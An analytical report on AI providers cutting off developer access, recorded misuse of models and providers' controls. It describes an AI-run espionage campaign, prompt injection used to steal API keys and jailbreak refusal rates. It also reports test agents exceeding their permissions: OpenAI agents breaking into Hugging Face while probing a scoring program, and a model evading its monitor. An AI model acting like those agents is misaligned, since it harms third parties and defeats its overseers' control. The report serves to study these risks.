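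According to an OpenAI help page (2026), these developers could instead enter their own OpenAI key, install OpenAI's Codex inside Cursor, or connect through a cloud company or gateway such as Amazon Bedrock. A personal key worked for Cursor's chat and for agents running on the user's computer, but not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents, scheduled automations or Cursor's command-line program, because Cursor supplies or chooses the models for those features.

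These alternatives do not fit well with OpenAI's stated reason. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would misuse its models' answers, the alternatives would still have let many of those answers appear inside a program SpaceX owned. But OpenAI or its partner could have identified and blocked the account behind each request, and SpaceX would no longer have bought OpenAI's models in bulk. The alternatives also directed some users to Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

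OpenAI extended Cursor's access beyond the 12 November cutoff without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026).

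OpenAI has not said what the protections are, so outsiders can't tell whether they solved the problem it described in August. Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX wanted to protect the value of its purchase and perhaps sell computing capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI eventually accepted conditions on use instead of a cut-off, even though the owner was the same one it had said it could not trust.

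### What the reasons have in common

The table sorts the cases by reason. "Main" and "secondary" refer to what the provider said, and "suspected" to what critics or analysts inferred.

| Case | Harmful use | Capacity or price | Competition | Distrust of an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | – | Secondary | Main | – |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | – | – | Main | – |
| xAI, January 2026 | – | – | Main | – |
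| Subscription logins, January 2026 | – | Suspected, besides technical problems | Suspected | – |
| OpenClaw, April 2026 | – | Main | Suspected | – |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Mentioned | – | Suspected | Main |

Competition was the main stated reason in three cases, and the providers have a reasonable argument. Companies commonly refuse to help a direct rival, and an AI model's answers can be used to train a competing model. The customers had also accepted terms that prohibited this. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's own terms were similar to those it had violated.

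However, a ban on building competing products can reach well beyond models. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell coding tools and general agents, so a developer who makes either could count as a competitor. Anthropic supplied Cognition, which suggests that it did not apply the term that broadly in 2025. Developers still depend on the provider's restraint, and Windsurf lost access over a sale that never took place.

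Notice periods varied even more than the reasons. OpenClaw's users had a day and Windsurf had less than a week, while Cursor had eleven weeks because its contract provided for them. Smaller firms that use an API on standard terms are unlikely to negotiate such a clause. The law may not help them either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off.

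### How many cases rested on safety?

None of the six cutoffs rested mainly on the danger that people would use a model to cause harm. OpenAI came closest to giving that reason when it said that custom contracts with large partners help provide "safety at scale" and that Astra gave it a new level of accountability for how customers used its models. But its specific complaints were about broken contracts.

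The routes that stayed open support this reading. Windsurf's users could still reach the same Claude models with their own API keys, and OpenClaw's users could pay more to continue as before. A provider that considered these uses dangerous would have had to close those routes too. Even the limits on rivals didn't change what Claude could do for everyone else.

The six prominent disputes between companies can't show how often providers restrict access for safety reasons. They illustrate relations between providers, developers and rivals, but reveal very little about ordinary enforcement against misuse. When a provider bans a fraudster or a hacker, it rarely names the account, and the user has little reason to complain in public. Safety also affects which functions a provider releases, and access to a function that was never released can't be cut off.

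The clearest interruption on security grounds came in June 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic restored global access two weeks later, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The interruption affected customers worldwide, whatever they were building, whereas the commercial cut-offs targeted particular firms or ways of paying.

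### Do outside customers get weaker models?

A provider could also disadvantage developers without cutting them off. In August 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that providers may weaken their models on security tasks for outside customers but not in their own products. A provider could do this with the same underlying model, for example by placing stricter filters on the API than on its own coding tool.

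None of the six cases confirms the report. Windsurf had to wait for Claude 4, and OpenAI withheld new models from Cursor, but Windsurf and Cursor both knew what they were missing. OpenAI's Daybreak programme openly gives approved security defenders more than it gives other customers, but both groups are outsiders. The Pragmatic Engineer discusses complaints about declining quality in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own product, so those complaints count against the report.

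If the report is accurate, safety could be part of the explanation. A provider can see more of what happens inside its own product, so it may decide that it can allow more there. The same policy would also make competing security products worse, and their developers might blame their own software for the failures.

Researchers could test the claim by repeatedly giving one model the same security tasks through both the API and the provider's own product. They would have to match the instructions, tools, memory and reasoning effort, because these can change results considerably, as OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 test showed. As a check, they could also run ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty in the same way. If the API did worse only on the security tasks, a deliberate restriction would be a more likely explanation than different agent software.

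## Does wider access lead to more misuse or loss of control?

The case against wider access has three parts. If more people can use a model, more of them will have harmful aims. If each of those people can use more functions, each can do more damage. And if the work passes through developers, resellers and several different models, nobody sees enough of it to recognize its purpose and stop it.

These effects multiply. Suppose M people try to do serious harm with a model, each would succeed with probability s if nobody intervened, and someone stops an attempt in time with probability d. The expected number of successes is

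M × s × (1 − d).

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 attempts at misuse (M), 1 percent would succeed if not stopped (s), and 80 percent of those are stopped (d). Two attempts then succeed. If wider access doubled the attempts, raised s to 1.5 percent and cut d to 60 percent, twelve would succeed. Moderate changes in all three numbers could therefore produce a sixfold increase. Critics of wider access have to show that it changes at least one of these numbers. M should leave out attempts by anyone who could do the same with another model.

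Providers' threat reports describe harm to real victims, while trials and evaluations record what people and models do under controlled conditions. Predictions about more capable models extrapolate beyond both kinds of evidence.

### Misuse that providers have recorded

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it links to the Chinese state, using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

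People chose the targets. The group's own program then divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which reached ordinary security tools through MCP. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators approved each move to the next stage. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

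Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Claude's output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports similar methods among lone individuals, criminals and state services in cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

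The table gives some of Anthropic's cases and the route by which the people involved reached Claude.

| Case | Harm recorded | Route to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Activist against political organizations | Break-ins and theft of personal data | Stolen API keys |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Data theft and extortion | Their own accounts, then keys stolen from victims |
| Network of dating apps | At least 25,000 people chatted with AI personas, which the apps passed off as human | Resellers with a changing stock of accounts |
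| Developer of spyware aimed at Iranians | Tools built and tested, no live attacks seen | Free accounts for Anthropic's chat program |
| Platform for virologists | None recorded, but research with possible military uses continued | Resellers and a service that kept no records |
| Researcher planning bird flu experiments | None recorded, plans at an early stage | An account used from a barred region through a US server |

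Hardly any of these people were ordinary third-party developers using an API on published terms. The espionage group worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and the spyware developer used a free chat account. The dating-app studio did build a product on someone else's model, so it comes closest to the danger that critics of open interfaces describe. The other cases are evidence of misuse, but weaker evidence that opening interfaces to developers increases it.

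OpenAI and Google report similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams and covert influence operations. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one set of accounts invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. The accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage their activity on several social networks.

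Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how attackers have moved from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. It also reports the first case Google has identified of an attacker using a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

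Large-scale misuse doesn't always cause much harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but Anthropic found few signs that real people read them. Most of the influence operations Anthropic discovered had little or no real audience. The exceptions mainly involved state media, which already had an audience.

Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they can't report misuse they didn't catch. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. It also has a position in this debate, since it uses the biology cases to argue that providers should reserve some functions for approved users.

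### Do more users bring more misuse?

Providers publish how many accounts they ban but rarely the figures needed to calculate rates of misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A higher count in a later period could mean that a larger share of customers misused Claude, that Claude had more customers, or that Anthropic got better at catching offenders. These explanations have different implications for decisions about access. Even if the rate of misuse stays the same, doubling the number of customers may double the number of victims.

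Who the new users are also matters. Anthropic argues that AI has removed much of the difference between a state-backed team and a person working alone, because the AI now supplies the labour. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organizations were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The engineers in Anthropic's weapons cases likewise had expertise and hardware before they used Claude.

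In most of the recorded cases, AI made capable people faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier period, when criminals and propagandists were mostly adding AI to their existing routines. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic found that high-risk users differed from the rest in how well they organized many steps and tools into one operation, and no longer in technical skill. A complete beginner may lack this organizing ability as well as technical skill.

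Formally excluding people has also had limited success. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in several regions, but customers there reached Claude through resellers, foreign servers and false identities. After Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026, its operator was back within days. If determined attackers already get in, the number of attackers will grow more slowly than the number of customers when providers publish open terms for developers.

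Honest customers can increase misuse too, because each one holds an API key that somebody can steal. Criminals search public code, phone apps and websites for keys that developers left exposed. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider bills the owner and records the requests as the owner's. The activist who attacked political organizations ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the owners' own. Wider access could therefore raise M and lower d even if every new developer had good intentions.

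### Which functions make a user more dangerous?

With a plain chat window, an attacker has to copy each command into another program and bring the result back. Tool calling and agent software remove that work. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests at the busiest times, often several per second, which no human could have done by hand. It also kept records of each attack, so the operators could resume after a break or hand the work to another team.

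The group in Anthropic's 2026 report that included the two students used the same combination of functions. A lead agent assigned tasks to many other agents, and saved files carried target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next. One of the group's workflows searched network equipment software for flaws and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Working at this pace would have been much harder without tools and memory.

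But a provider can't prevent such attacks only by keeping its own agent software closed. Several operators used PentAGI or programs derived from it. PentAGI is publicly available and organizes AI agents to attack computer systems. Such programs need only a model that can call tools, which is one of the most common API functions. The espionage group would probably have gained little from token probabilities or a common format for conversation histories. A request for open interfaces can include all of these functions, although their risks are very different.

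Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) suggest in *Position Paper* that access to a model's internal reasoning might also make the model easier to abuse. They criticize the use of a single spectrum from closed to open, because it can lead people to assume that risks and benefits grow evenly with every component a provider releases.

They also point out how little evidence there is on what each kind of access adds. They recommend that evaluators give a model the same tests for harmful abilities under each kind of access, such as a chat window, an API with tools and an API with fine-tuning. The threat reports can't replace such a comparison because they describe what attackers did with the functions they had, not how far the same people would have got with fewer.

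### A laboratory trial with beginners

Biology is the field where people most fear that AI will give unskilled users a dangerous ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers.

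For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks. The central tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

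Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

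The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with AI. At the low success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

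The result may not hold for later models. Participants had the most trouble getting help with the DNA task, where the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A model or specialized tool that made fewer of these mistakes could change the outcome. People may also get better at using AI. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate.

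Success was also easier in the trial than it would be outside it, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the project into separate tasks, and arranged for models without the usual filters. A beginner working alone would have none of this help. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether an interface with more functions would have helped more than a chat window.

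Little research has tested whether AI models' high scores on biology tests translate into better laboratory work. Hong and colleagues cite several works on this gap, including the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Their own trial supplies some of the missing evidence, but only for beginners.

The evidence on misuse by skilled users is mainly projection. Anthropic says its 2025 models clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current ones. It published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system.

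These cases are evidence of interest and of some real help with research. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't regard the cases as a sign that AI-assisted biological threats are imminent. The harm is still a projection, and its likelihood depends on the abilities of models that nobody has yet tested in a comparable trial.

### Connected tools as a way in

Users can be the victims of misuse as well as the attackers. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish them. Someone who can place text where a model will read it may therefore be able to give the model instructions, a technique known as prompt injection.

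An AI assistant's connections to data and tools may each be reasonable alone but dangerous in combination. For example, a coding assistant might summarize bug reports on GitHub. Anyone can write a bug report for a public project, so a stranger could hide an instruction in one. If the assistant can only read public reports, the worst likely result is a bad summary. If it can also open the user's private files and post messages, the instruction might make it publish something confidential.

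Attackers have already used prompt injection against AI companies. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained the vendor's keys for several providers' models. According to Anthropic, the group then used the stolen keys for further attacks and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. It hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from companies running LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to several providers' models.

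Criminals have also exploited developers who want cheap access to many models. One group offered discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers.

This risk comes from combining components, and developers can partly control it by choosing their suppliers and limiting what each tool may do. An open protocol such as MCP makes connections easier to build, and every new connection is another place where someone can plant instructions or steal a key. A provider could test a closed set of tools as a whole, whereas nobody can test every combination of thousands of MCP servers. Even a closed set would carry some of this risk, because a provider's own web search also brings strangers' text into the prompt.

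### When each provider sees only a part

People can split a harmful project across providers so that each one receives only requests that look ordinary. A scammer might ask one model for a friendly conversation, a second for a portrait and a third for a payment page.

A simple calculation shows how much information the division can hide. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is working on a certain harmful project with 12 steps, and each step is twice as common among such customers as among everyone else. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, a provider that sees k of them can estimate the odds that a customer is an offender as

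odds = 2^k / 10,000.

If one provider sees all 12 steps, it calculates a probability of about 29 percent (odds of 0.41 to 1) that the customer is an offender, which would justify having a person look at the account. If three providers see four steps each, each calculates a probability of only 0.16 percent. Each provider would then have to investigate more than 600 innocent customers for every offender.

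The dating-app studio divided its work among three models. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for more than 4,700 invented people. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio mixed in with them, and an image model made the profile pictures. Anthropic explains that Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The conversations did not show how the apps made money or that their users believed they were talking to humans.

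The virologists' platform used several models for a different reason: when Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude's refusals limited its own contribution, but the researchers could continue their work. Customers of such a platform are effectively limited only by the least restrictive model it offers.

OpenAI has seen the same pattern. In 2025 it described an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. Each provider can describe only its own part of such an operation unless others share what they know.

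People who misuse a model can also divide their work within a single provider. In the espionage campaign, each job that Claude received looked legitimate by itself, and Anthropic recognized the attack only after it had been going on for some time. The developer of the Iranian spyware used accounts in 16 separate organizations. Anthropic had all of this information on its own servers, and the difficulty was in connecting it. Several competing companies would first have to share the information with each other.

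The people behind these cases combined models without any agreement between the providers, so keeping APIs incompatible would not have stopped them. Common formats would save them some programming, as they do for honest developers. A gateway that can move a request from one model to another could help either group, and its operator might see more of the project than any single provider.

Resellers can hide who is using a model, and zero data retention means the provider has no earlier requests to compare with new ones. Many companies want zero data retention for good reasons, such as protecting medical or legal records. The virologists' platform used zero data retention to hide the content of its requests.

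Providers have not always used the control they had over third-party products. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress's *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* found that providers applied extra filters to their own chat programs but required hardly any safety measures from developers who used their APIs. It also pointed out that filters examine what a model writes, so they can miss a harmful use such as hiding from people that they are talking to an AI. The dating apps hid this from people two years later.

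Kembery and colleagues warn that careless access decisions can leave companies and governments with less insight into how people use AI, but this warning is about models that anyone can download. The provider of a hosted model still receives every request, even if it can't always infer much from them.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions in tests

Loss of control means that an AI system does something the people running it did not want and they fail to stop it in time. Unlike misuse, it does not require anyone involved to have a harmful aim.

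In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. In an investigation published in August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

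The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also recorded agents going beyond what testers had allowed. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 percent). That rate applies to the tasks and permissions in the institute's tests, so a company can't use it to predict how often an agent would do the same while answering customers' emails.

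The harm at Hugging Face was real, even though it began in a test, while the institute's count describes behaviour under test conditions. OpenAI and the institute, not third-party developers, ran the agents, and the same could have happened at a laboratory that sold no API access. The two cases therefore provide no direct evidence that wider access causes loss of control.

If a model tends to exceed its instructions when it has tools and a difficult goal, developers who buy access to it get the same tendency. The developer decides what the agent can reach, and the provider can't see what the developer's tools do between requests. Wider use also makes rare failures happen more often. If an agent did something seriously wrong in one task out of a million, a laboratory might never notice during its tests, but it would happen about ten times a day if customers ran ten million tasks daily.

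This inference is limited because OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking, whereas most developers give theirs ordinary work and fewer opportunities to do damage. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 can't break into another company, even if it misbehaves. Some developers will set permissions more carefully than a laboratory deliberately testing dangerous abilities, but others will give an agent all their passwords.

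The Hugging Face case also weakens the assumption that AI agents are safe if the provider runs them itself. OpenAI controlled the model, the agents and the test environment, so no reseller or outside developer limited what it could see. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

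## How well can a provider control misuse through its interface?

To stop misuse of a hosted model, a provider can check a customer's identity, leave out a function, limit the number of requests, filter their content, monitor an account over time, ban it, or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some figures on how well these measures work, but few outsiders have checked those figures.

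### Why structured access depends on the provider's servers

Debates about dangerous AI research used to be about what to publish and what to keep secret. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy of it. A developer can therefore keep the weights and still let others use the model, under rules the developer can enforce.

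Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model doesn't separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run it in full.

Structured access requires two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. To prevent the model from being used for medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining or copying the model to get around those limits.

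A developer can try to control how people use and modify a model that runs on their own computers, for example by encrypting the weights. Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle", because the developer can't watch what users do and a skilled attacker may break the protection. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can monitor requests, change the rules after release and allow some modifications, such as fine-tuning on examples it has vetted.

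Critics object that controlling misuse through an interface gives a lot of power to companies that also sell the service. Shevlane accepts the concern and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, but he doubts that publishing models would spread power evenly. For example, anyone can obtain handcuffs, but mainly the police may lawfully use them. Likewise, an employee who can obtain AI surveillance software still can't install it to monitor the boss.

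### Identity, functions and rate limits

In February 2026 OpenAI began to offer fuller security functions to customers who verified their identity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). According to Botcrawl, individuals go through an automated identity check, while companies apply through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI also asks for phishing-resistant logins and lets organizations confirm that their own login system has this protection.

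Secure logins make it harder to take over an approved account, but they may not help against stolen API keys, which often work without a login. Confirming who a user is also doesn't prove that they have good intentions. For example, the scientists who used Claude for research with possible military uses might have passed a check of their qualifications.

A provider can also limit misuse by restricting which functions customers may call. Developers who use an API can usually rewrite earlier parts of a conversation before sending it back. Some people used this to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which they could then use to train another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it changed the API so that new accounts could no longer edit the earlier conversation and still keep the record of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that existing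 accounts will lose this function when later models come out, and that a small number of customers will have to adjust their software.

Removing a function is more reliable than filtering because the provider doesn't have to guess anyone's purpose. But honest users lose the function too.

Rate limits restrict how many requests a customer can send. Shevlane recommends them as a defense against model copying, which takes a very large number of answers. If a copier needs 10 million answers and each account can get 1,000 a day, one account would take 27 years, but 5,000 accounts would take two days. Anthropic says that people who copy models often use thousands of fake accounts, so rate limits depend on identity checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. Rate limits also do little against an attacker who needs only a few answers.

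### Filters and their safety margin

Many of the filters on requests and answers are classifiers, smaller AI models trained to recognize prohibited tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules on what to block and trains the classifier on examples prepared from those rules. When the classifier detects a restricted request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to a less capable Claude model instead. OpenAI uses classifiers and also trains the model itself to refuse prohibited requests.

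Harmful and harmless work can look the same. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier should reach only harmless material. This also blocks requests from people whose ordinary work falls within the margin.

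In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, and said at the time that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". In an informal test by seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

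Anthropic reported a much lower figure, saying that requests went to the weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Both figures can be right, because the test concentrated on sensitive subjects and most sessions don't involve them. But the average would have been a poor guide for a biology teacher, whose requests are more likely to touch on those subjects.

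In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Health questions and schoolwork benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so researchers could not yet use Fable for professional biology or drug development.

Anthropic also reports that its security filters interrupt Fable 5.1 about 60 percent less often per Claude Code session than they did Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, and part comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write code that exploits them.

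It is harder to measure how many harmful requests get through. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of jailbreaks seeking prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI uses classifiers and account monitoring in addition to the model's refusals, so the calculation doesn't predict how often attacks on Astra succeed, but it shows why OpenAI needs those other measures. The test also can't cover jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

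Filters can also be invisible to users. At launch, Anthropic deliberately had Fable 5 give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic chose to hide this from users but reversed that decision after complaints. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as calling its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

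The change made the filter easier to get around. Anthropic said it would have to block more broadly as a result, which would stop more legitimate work. But a visible filter lets developers tell a blocked request from a fault in their own program. The Information reported a different practice, involving security tasks and outside customers, but Anthropic's hidden filter confirms that a provider can weaken a model's answers without telling users.

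### Monitoring, bans and interrupted work

Filters that examine one message at a time can miss a harmful project split across several messages, so OpenAI reviews more of a user's activity when it considers the account high-risk. It also trains Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from these accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic to its strongest models be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic said the records would help it detect complex attacks and would not be used to train models.

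OpenAI also monitors every Astra request that involves tools, in case the model itself does something unauthorized. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this requires significant computing power. When the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A false alarm can therefore disrupt an outside developer's product more than OpenAI's own.

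Long tasks make such interruptions more likely. If a monitor wrongly stops one step in 10,000, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has almost a 10 percent chance of being interrupted. OpenAI warns that the monitor may stop long-running agents even when their work has no obvious connection to security.

The monitor examines the model's reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring.

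Astra did better in tests of whether it would break the rules in the first place. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, so the results don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

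A provider that detects misuse can ban the account, but the person may return, as the operator of the virologists' platform did. Identity checks make returning harder because the person needs a new identity as well as a new account. They also make a mistaken ban more harmful to an honest user, who has no other identity to use.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Withdrawing a model stops everyone from using it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

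The order restricted only foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit it. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

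Anthropic concluded that the researchers had only entered the safety margin and had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. But the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, so officials may have thought the original safeguards needed fixing.

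The new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others. After 18 days without access, customers got a model whose classifier also interrupts more harmless programming and debugging. The law firm Steptoe advised companies not to let critical work depend on a single model.

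The government allowed a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again before Fable 5 returned. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it could come back earlier because Anthropic knew who was using it.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it makes possible, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. The scale could help companies and governments distinguish a minor bypass from one that justifies withdrawing a model.

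### How many alarms are false?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones. The share of flags that are correct is

(0.99 × 100) / (0.99 × 100 + 0.001 × 9,999,900) ≈ 0.01.

About one flag in a hundred is right. Now suppose the provider requires verification, which leaves 10,000 accounts, 20 of them malicious. The same detector gives very different results:

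| | Open to everyone | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 20 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 99 | About 20 |
| Honest accounts flagged | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1% | About 66% |

If each flagged account takes an employee half an hour to review, the open service requires about 5,000 hours of review and the verified one about 15. But verification also shuts out almost 10 million honest accounts to remove 80 malicious ones.

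Two flags in three are now right because the share of accounts that are malicious has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 500, not because the detector has improved. A higher share of correct flags therefore doesn't mean that verification is good at keeping attackers out, since if it kept all of them out, every remaining flag would be false.

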